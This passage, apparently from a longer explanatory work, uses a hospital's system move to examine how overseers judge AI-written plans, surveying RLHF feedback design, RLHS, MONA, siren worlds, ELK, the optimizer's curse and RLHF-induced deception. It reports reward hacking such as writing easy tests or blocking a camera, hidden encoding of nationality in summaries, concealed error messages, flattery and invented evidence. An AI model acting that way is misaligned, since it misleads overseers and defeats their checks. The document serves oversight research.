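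The objection also can't remove probability from the decision, because preparing for a future costs money. Suppose the hospital would lose £300,000 if the supplier failed, and could prevent the loss by keeping the old system ready as a fallback. If p is the chance of failure, L the loss and c the cost of the fallback, the fallback pays for itself on average when:

p × L > c

If the fallback costs £40,000, it is worth buying when the chance of failure is above about 13%. At a 10% chance, the expected saving is only £30,000. The hospital might still buy it to avoid a large loss, but an overseer who took the four scenarios as equally likely would put the chance at 50% and think the fallback was clearly worth buying. If it cost only £2,000, it would be worth buying at any chance above about 0.7%, so the overseer could approve it without a good estimate. Constructed scenarios are most useful for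 finding cheap protections like this, because errors in the probabilities matter least for them.

### When the overseer must say yes or no

An overseer who can still change the plan can ask, for each scenario, which step would fail first and what would prevent that failure. The freight experts made a similar comparison when they looked for investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none. At the hospital, staffing the telephone line for longer might help both if patients resist the website and if the supplier has trouble. The planner could add the longer hours to the plan before the overseer decides.

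To make the final decision, an overseer also needs to know how likely each scenario is, which the scenarios don't provide. Suppose one version of the plan fails whenever the supplier is unreliable, and another fails whenever patients resist the website. Each fails in two of the four scenarios, but with the chances given earlier, the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 70%. An overseer who compared them by counting scenarios would think they were equally safe.

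The chances have to come from elsewhere, such as the record of similar moves or a large number of random runs. The overseer can also estimate the plan's chance of success before reading any scenarios, then estimate it again afterwards. If the estimate drops from 70% to 50%, they can ask what they learned. The drop is justified if they learned of a clause that lets the supplier withdraw after six months, but not if they were only swayed by a gripping account of the supplier's last day in business.

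## Training on human feedback about distant outcomes

When a gripping story in the preview leads an overseer to reject a sound plan, the mistake affects one hospital. But if developers use that decision to train the AI agent that wrote the plan, the mistake also affects later plans. For example, if raters tend to prefer plans with cheerful summaries, training pushes the agent to write cheerful summaries for every hospital that uses it.

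The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example of a model that told users what they wanted to hear. After an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a user told the model about feeling like both a god and a prophet, and it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Someone who rates such a reply immediately may like it and learn its consequences only later.

A rating like this is foresight feedback, because the rater has to predict the consequences. Hindsight feedback comes after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences. Training needs thousands of ratings, and nobody can wait nine months for each one, so researchers have looked for something that people can judge sooner.

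### Choosing the length of a clip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. For each pair, the rater picked the clip with the better behaviour, called them equal, or declined to compare them. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

Christiano and colleagues chose this length based on how long people took to judge clips. With very short clips, raters needed a while just to understand the situation, so cutting the clip further saved little time. With longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true. The reward model learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. With single frames, the robots would have needed many more comparisons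 to learn equally well.

Short clips also made better use of people's time than whole recordings. Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier researchers who had asked about whole recordings, in less than 10 times as many hours.

This worked well for behaviour that a rater can recognise within a second or two. The researchers trained a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. But in the game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A clip of the hospital's eye clinic would have the same problem, because it could show 31 callers waiting on a Monday morning but not whether leftover duplicate records will stop patients from getting their reminders three months later.

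Researchers still use clips, although according to *SP3O* (2026), nobody has justified the advantage of clips over full-length recordings or examined it theoretically. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the clips but asks raters to record their reasons for each choice, and trains the reward model to predict those reasons as well as the choices.

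### Judging the clip or the future it leads to

Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters add up the rewards within each clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, the chance that a rater prefers the first is:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and argue that people also consider where a clip leads. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape is the only damage in either clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

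Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. When chance plays no part, the formula is:

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

V is the total reward someone could still earn from a given point by acting as well as possible. Suppose a rater compares two months of the hospital's move. In month A, staff skip cleaning up patient records and answer the telephones quickly. In month B, they clean up the records and the queues grow.

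| | V at the start | Reward during the month | V at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month A | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Month B | 9 | −1 | 10 | 0 |

A rater who judges by partial return prefers month A with 95% probability, while one who judges by regret prefers month B with 98% probability.

Knox and colleagues tested the two models by asking people recruited online to choose between short trips by a delivery vehicle on a grid of roads. Regret predicted their choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that suited people better. Regret also separates good decisions from lucky ones, whereas buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return even if it was a bad decision.

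However, the regret model assumes that raters recognise the best action when they see it, and Knox and colleagues say this is less true of raters with less expertise. Many NLP experts couldn't tell from a description which research method would work better. If raters of the hospital's plan have the same trouble, the forecasts in their choices may be wrong.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the training method assumes they judge by partial return. The reward model then learns how far each action falls short of the best one. If it learned this perfectly, the best behaviour would stay the same, which may explain why a method with a doubtful assumption has worked well. The paper applies this analysis to ChatGPT and similar chatbots, whose training scores each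 reply without adding anything for the rest of the conversation. This makes sense if the rater's judgement of a reply already includes its later effects, but it also means that those effects can influence training only through the rater's forecast.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up the 2022 paper's suggestion that training or the design of the rating screen could influence how people judge. For example, a form for the hospital could ask either "How well did this month go?" or "How good a position is the hospital in now?", and the two questions might get quite different answers for month A.

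### Rating events that haven't happened

Developers can show people a possible future instead of asking them to imagine one. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a world model on records of an agent's random actions. They used it to generate hypothetical sequences of events, and a user labelled each step as good, neutral or unsafe. They trained a reward model on these labels.

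The method, called ReQueST, generates four kinds of hypothetical events. Some are events that several versions of the reward model score differently. Others get very high scores from the reward model, which can expose reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. The rest are events with very low scores and events unlike any the user has already labelled.

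In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap during training and close to it afterwards. Methods that used human feedback only on the agent's real trips never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one.

A setting in the method controls how realistic the hypothetical events are. Realistic events worked best in a car-racing game, where strange images could be hard for a user to interpret. In the navigation task, the method had to generate unlikely events, because realistic trips rarely reached the trap.

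This approach separates two judgements that an overseer usually makes together: how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. A rater at the hospital could judge how bad it would be for 400 patients to miss their reminders without estimating the probability. The world model would supply that later, when the agent compared plans. Showing many rare disasters could mislead an overseer who counts them, but a rater doesn't need to count them to judge how bad each one is.

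The users in these experiments were computer programs that always gave the right label, so the results don't show how well people would do. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later tried the method with real people. The method reduced unsafe behaviour during training to about a tenth of the usual amount, though some tasks, presumably including a nine-month hospital move, would need a more accurate world model.

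### Judging a book by summaries of its parts

Researchers can also divide a long task into parts short enough for people to judge. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, did this with books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A language model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. At each stage, raters compared two summaries with the text the model had just summarised, so they did not have to read the whole book. Having them read it would have cost more than 50 times as much per rating.

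For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, its summaries scored well below those written by people. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single stage, because errors built up from one stage to the next.

Someone who read only one part of a book could not detect some of the errors. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character is asked for her hand. The model described this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also point out that a small detail early in a mystery novel may turn out to matter only at the end.

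Rating the hospital's 12 steps one at a time would have the same weakness. The clean-up of records in step 2 could look good enough to someone who doesn't know how step 5 will use them. Unlike the readers of a finished novel, nobody can look ahead to find out.

### RLHS: rating after a simulated outcome

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows raters simulated consequences of an AI system's advice before they give a rating. It is meant to stop the system from earning high ratings by making people too optimistic.

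The paper defines a user's utility as the total value of what happens after the conversation with the AI system ends at time k:

U = Σ γ^t × r(s_t, a_t), added up from t = k to t = k + N

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, a_t is what the user does, and r is how much the user values the result. N is how far ahead the total goes, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight. The foresight and hindsight values are both averages of this utility:

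V_foresight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

EU(s, z) is the expected utility of a user with state of mind z when the true state of the world is s. In the foresight value, s comes from the user's beliefs b, which the AI system's words can change. In the hindsight value, s comes from the world model, whose information w doesn't include the conversation. z appears in both formulas because it affects what the user does next.

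Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The training for shopping worked as follows:

1. A simulated customer asks a shop's chatbot about three products. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot has the full list of features.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
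3. The world model provides the outcome, such as whether the television has 8K resolution.
4. The customer compares this experience with one at another shop and picks the better service.
5. The developers use 10,000 of these choices to train the chatbot.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained other chatbots on choices made without step 3. The customer and the world model were both Llama-3.1-70B, a language model from Meta, and the chatbots were much smaller models.

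Utility was 0 for a customer who bought nothing and −1 for one whose purchase didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for one chatbot, trained either with a reward model or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the choices without a reward model. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

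| Training method | When the customer rated the service | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on ratings given before the outcome learned to please customers while selling them the wrong products. In one example, a customer needed 8K resolution, and the chatbot recommended a $1,010 television whose resolution was not specified. The version trained on simulated outcomes recommended a suitable one for $1,438.

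These results come from partial hindsight, in which customers learned only about the product they had bought. Liang and colleagues also tried oracle hindsight, which gives the customer all the outcome information. Partial hindsight can reward a chatbot for hiding a better option. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with partial hindsight named only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer would find out that the dishwasher had the racks, but not that a cheaper one did too. Likewise, if raters see the simulated result of only the plan they chose, they can't penalise an agent for leaving out a better plan.

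### The study with 200 participants

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, who each had one shopping task with a set requirement. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

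| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so developers who relied on these initial ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher initial ratings tended to have made better purchases, but the other chatbot's ratings had no clear relation to purchase quality and so didn't help identify bad purchases.

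This is strong evidence about what the chatbots had learned, but it doesn't show that people judge better after seeing a simulated outcome. A language model gave the ratings used in training, and the 200 participants only tested the results. In a separate check, Liang and colleagues compared the language model's choices with those of 30 people in each of ten situations. The model picked the same shop as the majority every time and matched people's purchases with 95% accuracy. But with only ten situations, its true rate of agreement with the majority could be as low as about 70%.

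The shopping tasks were also much simpler than judging a hospital's plan. A customer finds out in one step whether a television has 8K resolution. The head of outpatient services would have to weigh shorter queues against fewer visits from older patients, and some of these effects might appear long after the move. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need a more adaptable simulation.

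They also prove a limit on the error from stopping a simulation early. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, the error in comparing two AI systems is at most:

γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is a week and γ is 0.99, so that the largest possible total is 100. If the simulation stops after 39 weeks, or about nine months, the error could be as large as 67. The real error would usually be much smaller, but a simulation that ends when the hospital switches off the old system could miss most of the slow harm to patients.

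### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps if the AI system's words can't influence it. A chatbot gains nothing by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution if the simulation will then show that it doesn't. The simulation may be wrong about some televisions, but its errors will be the same whatever the chatbot says.

To test this, they replaced the large world model with the chatbot's own, much weaker model. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. The drop was small enough to be due to chance.

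The argument has a gap, because the chatbot's words can change which purchase the customer makes, even though they can't change the outcome of a given purchase. Suppose a hospital plan has a 40% chance of success. Success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and rejecting the plan is worth 0, so approving it is worth −0.2 on average. If the world model wrongly predicts a 60% chance of success, the simulated value of approval is +0.2. An agent that persuades the overseer to approve the plan will then tend to get better ratings than an agent whose honest account leads to rejection.

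An agent can also learn which kinds of plan the world model overrates. If the simulation leaves out the link to billing, plans that skip testing that link will look faster and cheaper. Keeping the agent's words out of the simulation doesn't prevent this. The rater also remembers the conversation, so charming advice could affect the rating directly. The weaker model's errors did little harm in a simple task, but errors that consistently favour bad plans could do much more.

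The number of simulated outcomes each rater sees also matters. Suppose plan A has an 80% chance of saving the hospital £50,000 and a 20% chance of losing it £500,000, and plan B changes nothing. If each rater sees one random outcome of each plan, plan A will win 80% of the comparisons, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. Yet plan A loses £60,000 on average. The raters have judged every outcome correctly, but a choice between two outcomes doesn't record how much worse the loss is. Knox and colleagues (2022) proved a related result about raters who always pick the better outcome. A rater who saw 20 outcomes of plan A would typically see four large losses and could take their size into account.

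No published study seems to have tested RLHS with human raters in training or on plans that take months. Newer work uses hindsight without human raters. In *HINT-SD* (2026), a language model reviews an agent's failed attempt, finds the step where advice would have helped, and writes that advice. The agent learned more from this than from the raw results of its actions. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of replayed real events. After each simulated day, an agent can receive a record of its past commitments and how they turned out.

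Other developers still train on immediate ratings from simulated people. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a small assistant learned from ratings that simulated users gave after each turn of a conversation, and its replies then met more of the requirements on a checklist. But a checklist can't measure whether users would have been happy with the advice a month later.

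### MONA: approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prefer to rely on the overseer's foresight. Their method, MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. For example, the hospital's agent could choose two unusually quiet clinics for the pilot in step 7, and then earn a high score when the pilot goes well.

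Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such tricks because it gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow. It trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of:

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

MONA replaces the second part with the overseer's forecast:

reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

An agent trained with MONA would be rewarded for choosing quiet clinics only if the overseer thought this would help the move. A good result in the pilot would not raise the score for step 7.

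In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned points when it passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, and its programs did badly on independent tests. With MONA, the model earned fewer points in training but wrote better programs. In another experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. It could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

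Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS deals with undesirable single actions, such as a flattering answer, which MONA can't prevent. But they warn that ratings based on consequences can bring back tricks that take several steps.

Their evidence comes from a task in which a language model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers set up the task so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when the approval didn't depend on the outcome. But when the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval, the model again encoded nationality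 in the summary.

RLHS has a similar weakness, because its simulated customer also reads the chatbot's words and acts on them. Farquhar and colleagues consider approval safest when it rests on the overseer's own predictions. They rank forecasts from a research team or a prediction market second, and simulations that the overseer completes third. Simulations that the AI system completes lose most of MONA's benefit, although the agent still can't learn to exploit anything in the real world that the simulation leaves out. A detailed simulation might therefore help the hospital's overseer decide on one plan but still be a risky basis for training.

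A weakness of MONA is that it depends on human forecasts. In the camera experiment, the agent could still learn to behave well when the researchers added random errors to the forecasts. But a shared preference for cheerful plans isn't random, and training could still reinforce it. MONA also misses good strategies that people don't understand. For example, an overseer would probably not have approved a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant.

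Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. For the hospital, moving a whole wave of clinics might be too large a step, while copying one clinic's appointments might be small enough. They also hope to improve overseers' judgment with methods such as Wu and colleagues' summaries, but doubt that these will be enough for the most capable AI systems. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for existing systems.

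An overseer can't rate every step of thousands of training plans, so a reward model would have to learn to imitate the overseer's approval. Heath tried a version of this in the camera task. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when the approval was exact. The short training may explain much of the gap, because Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million.

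## When the planner also writes the preview

An honest planner can leave a danger out of a summary by mistake. If an AI agent writes both the plan and the preview, and developers train it on overseers' approvals, the training can reinforce such omissions without anyone intending it, because plans with reassuring previews are approved more often. Even without such training, if an agent drafts a hundred plans and submits the one that looks best, that plan will usually look better than it is.

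### Siren worlds

Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, took this problem to its extreme. He imagined a hostile, superintelligent AI that could only design possible futures for the world and show them to people, who would approve or reject them. He then argued that a search through possible futures is dangerous even with no hostile AI behind it:

1. People inspect a future with a limited set of checks, which are far simpler than the future itself.
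2. Many futures can pass the same checks, including some that are terrible in ways the checks miss.
3. A search for the future that passes best favours anything that improves the impression, whether or not it improves the future.
4. A truly good future puts little effort into impressing an inspector. In a happy society, people don't keep announcing that they are happy.
5. The futures at the top of the ranking are therefore likely to be ones that mainly look good.

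Armstrong calls these "marketing worlds". A "siren world" seems irresistible but hides terrible harm. He relates the argument to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose the hospital's overseer judges plans by their finishing date, the length of the telephone queue and the share of missed appointments. An agent that searches widely for the plan with the best scores on these measures might find one that shortens the queue by cutting callers off after five minutes. An automatic check could catch that plan, but the search would then favour plans that score well and pass the check.

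Armstrong suggests searching less hard. People could pick at random from the futures they find acceptable, or limit the search to a few real choices. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures. He thinks that is few enough to make a marketing world unlikely, as long as none of the decisions gives power to an AI that optimises for the checks. But picking at random doesn't help if the agent decides which acceptable plans the overseer sees.

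One commenter objected that nobody can search through whole universes. Armstrong replied that the same problem arises when an AI simulates the consequences of one choice and people glance at the result before approving it. Previews are meant for almost exactly that situation. The commenter also asked why anyone would let an untrustworthy AI choose the futures when a trustworthy one could explain what is good. That is a fair point about a hostile AI, but the hospital's agent is more likely to be useful and only partly reliable.

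The commenter also compared the problem to overfitting, in which a model learns the random noise in its data. Armstrong answered that the AI is instead learning the wrong target, people's approval rather than a good choice. More data usually reduces overfitting, but more records of approvals would only teach the AI more precisely what overseers approve.

A stronger objection is that a high rank on an imperfect measure doesn't make a plan bad. If the overseer's checks are the best guide available, the top-ranked plan should still be better on average than a random acceptable plan. Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the fourth step, in which making a plan look good takes effort away from improving it. How much this matters depends on how large the errors are and how hard the agent searches.

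### The guarded diamond

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a related problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), in which a building full of sensors and machinery protects a diamond from thieves. A model predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video. The planner might find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, according to *Core assumptions of ELK*, which quotes the report.

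The predicted video would still show a diamond, even if it were sharper or ran for a week. Extra cameras might help, but a complicated enough plan could fool them too. Yet the model must in some sense have taken the tampering into account, because it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

The hospital could have the same problem without a thief. Suppose that in step 5 the agent drops any appointment it can't match to a patient. A patient can't miss an appointment that no longer exists, so the recorded share of missed appointments might even fall. A preview could correctly predict this figure for every clinic and every week while hundreds of patients waited for appointments the agent had dropped.

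ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* compares this kind of failure to a test for prime numbers. The test checks whether aⁿ − a is divisible by n, where n is the number being tested and a is any smaller number. Every prime passes for every choice of a, but so does 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. Someone could run the test on 561 500 times and still wrongly conclude that it is prime, while dividing by 3 once would show that it isn't. Similarly, the hospital's overseer would learn more from a figure for how many patients each clinic sees than from another hundred pages about missed appointments.

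The overseer could also ask the agent directly whether any appointments will vanish, but training it to answer honestly is difficult. Developers can reward correct answers only where they can check them. An agent that reports its own best estimate would do well on those questions, and so would an agent that predicts what the checkers believe. The two would give different answers only when the checkers were wrong, which is when the overseer most needs an honest answer.

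*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two results about this problem for an idealised agent that performs perfectly under any conditions. If the checkers make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent will always end up giving the answers the checkers would accept. If the checkers make no mistakes during training but would make some later, training that depends only on the agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty. The second result doesn't mean that every agent will be dishonest after flawless feedback, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine how an agent works inside.

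### The optimizer's curse

An agent can mislead an overseer even if it writes every preview honestly. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option will tend to be worth less than its estimate.

The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

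Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for options that are all equally good. With three options, the average disappointment is 0.85 times the standard deviation of the estimates, and with ten it is 1.54 times. The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but by less than the original paper reported. For three options with true values one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

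To apply this to an agent's plans, suppose their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The overseer's score for each plan is its true value plus an independent error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. If the agent submits the plan with the highest of 100 scores, the averages are:

winner's score = 2.51 × √(1 + s²)

winner's true value = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

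The 2.51 is the average highest value in 100 draws from a standard bell curve. It would be 1.54 for 10 plans and 3.85 for 10,000.

| Plans compared | Spread of the error (s) | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

If one unit is £100,000, an overseer with an error spread of 1 would expect the best-looking of 100 plans to be worth about £350,000, but its true value would average about £180,000. A better preview that halved the error would lower the top plan's estimated value but raise its average true value to about £220,000.

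In this model, a wider search finds better plans on average but also increases the disappointment. The agent submits only one plan, so the overseer may not know that it searched at all. It is therefore worth asking how many plans the agent considered and how it chose between them.

Some errors do less damage because they affect every plan in much the same way. If the agent overestimates the software supplier's reliability in every plan, all the scores rise and the ranking stays about the same, but the overseer will still expect too much from whichever plan is chosen.

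More detail can make the error smaller or larger. Suppose a detailed preview halves the honest error from 1 to 0.5, but also lets the agent add charming scenes and reassuring charts. If this polish varies between plans independently of their value, with a standard deviation of 1.5, the total error has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The best-looking plan is then worth 1.3 on average, compared with 1.8 for the brief preview. The detailed preview leads to better choices only if the standard deviation of the polish is below about 0.87.

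Detail therefore helps when it reduces the overseer's error, for example by showing how long a booking takes on the new screen, but does harm when it mainly gives the agent more to polish. If the agent polishes every preview equally, the overseer's ranking of the plans won't change, but an overseer who approves every plan above a fixed score will approve too many.

Armstrong's argument also holds only if polish lowers a plan's true value. Suppose each unit of polish lowers it by half a unit, perhaps because money spent on a smart website leaves less for clerks. If polish has a spread of 3 and the honest error a spread of 0.5, the best-looking of 100 plans would be worth about 1.7 less than an average plan. With a polish spread below 2, the best-looking plan would still be better than average. So a marketing world is possible, but only when polish varies a lot and lowers true value.

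Smith and Winkler recommend a correction that moves each estimate towards what the decision-maker expected beforehand. In this example, the overseer would divide each score by 1 + s², where s is the spread of that score's error. If one plan scores 3 with an error spread of 1, and another scores 2 with a spread of 0.5, the corrected scores are 1.5 and 1.6, so the plan with the lower original score is the better choice.

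Ben-Haim points out that the correction requires probabilities the decision-maker may not know. A hierarchical model can estimate them from many similar cases. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a paper published a year later. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a newer correction for experiments, where selection also biases the usual estimates. Hospitals have few comparable plans to learn from, and past errors would be a poor guide if the agent had since become better at polishing.

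### Raters who see part of the work

Training can create this polish even when the raters are sensible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent learns when raters see only part of its work. In its examples, an agent installs software and a rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation may look the same in the log as one the agent never attempted.

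For example, suppose a failure is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has hidden a failure, so values the log at −0.5. The rater would value an openly reported failure at −5. Training on these ratings would teach the agent to hide its failures. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", because the agent gets better ratings by making people overestimate its work.

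Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can produce a long log showing that it worked. The rater would rather not read the log, but training will still favour it if the rater distrusts silence enough. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification" and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Similarly, if the hospital's overseers marked down every short preview, they could train the agent to write sixty pages when two would be enough.

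Under simplifying assumptions, Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these problems occurs whenever the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't the best. The mismatch would disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. For instance, a rater who knew the agent always discarded error messages wouldn't find an empty log reassuring.

The researchers also tried a training method that accounts for what the rater could see. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best behaviour, and the new one found it in three, once by luck. The new method requires knowing what raters believe about things they can't see, which would be difficult to establish for real people. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing cheap ratings based on a partial view with some expensive ones based on a full view.

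### Learning to persuade

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such training on real people. One language model answered questions about passages of several thousand words and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. For each task, people judged the model's work from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced it. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program.

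The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, using either people's general preferences between chatbots or judgements of answers to this kind of question. In the table of results, a false approval means that someone accepted a wrong answer or program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judgement errors before and after | False approvals before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
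| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

People approved more of the models' work after training, although its accuracy had barely improved. With arguments from the model trained on task judgements, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

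The question-answering model learned to pick out favourable evidence, invent evidence and make consistent arguments for false conclusions. The programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, and its programs became harder to read. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

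A hospital's agent could learn similar habits. If overseers always check whether the costs add up but seldom ask about duplicate records, training will favour plans whose costs add up, even if they create duplicate records. A longer preview wouldn't necessarily help, because the question-answering model misled people with the arguments meant to explain its answers.

These models were small even for 2024, and the raters had little time, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents mislead people. But the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues later trained on immediate ratings also learned to please customers with bad advice, and a later proof by Friedl and colleagues gives a general reason to expect agents to learn their raters' mistakes. None of this work tested months-long plans.

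Looking inside a model for signs of deception isn't yet a dependable safeguard either. Wen and colleagues tried a technique that was almost perfect at detecting a flaw researchers had planted, but it did no better than chance on misleading answers that arose from ordinary training.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different approach. In the diamond example, this means finding the normal reason why the diamond appears safe, then checking whether that reason still applies in a new case. Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested detectors based on this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

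### A preview from a separate system

The hospital could have a different AI system write the preview after the agent has chosen its plan. This stops the agent from choosing the wording, and it can also remove the optimizer's curse. In the example with 100 plans and equal spreads, the winning plan scores about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8. If a second system scores only that plan, with errors unrelated to the agent's, its score will be about 1.8 on average, because its errors didn't affect the agent's choice and are as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

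This benefit depends on the two systems making different mistakes. Developers might build both on the same language model, or the hospital might give both the same incomplete records. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second system's average score for the winner will be about 3.2, nearly as misleading as the first system's.

Repeated attempts can also undo the benefit. Suppose a plan has a true value of 0, the preview's error has a spread of 1, and the overseer approves anything that scores above 1.5. The plan has about a 7% chance of passing on one attempt. If the agent can submit 20 differently worded versions, each with an independent error, there is about a 75% chance that at least one passes. The hospital could reduce this risk by counting rejected versions and keeping a second preview system that the agent has never consulted. Developers would also have to avoid training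 the agent on the second system's scores, or the agent could learn which plans that system overrates.

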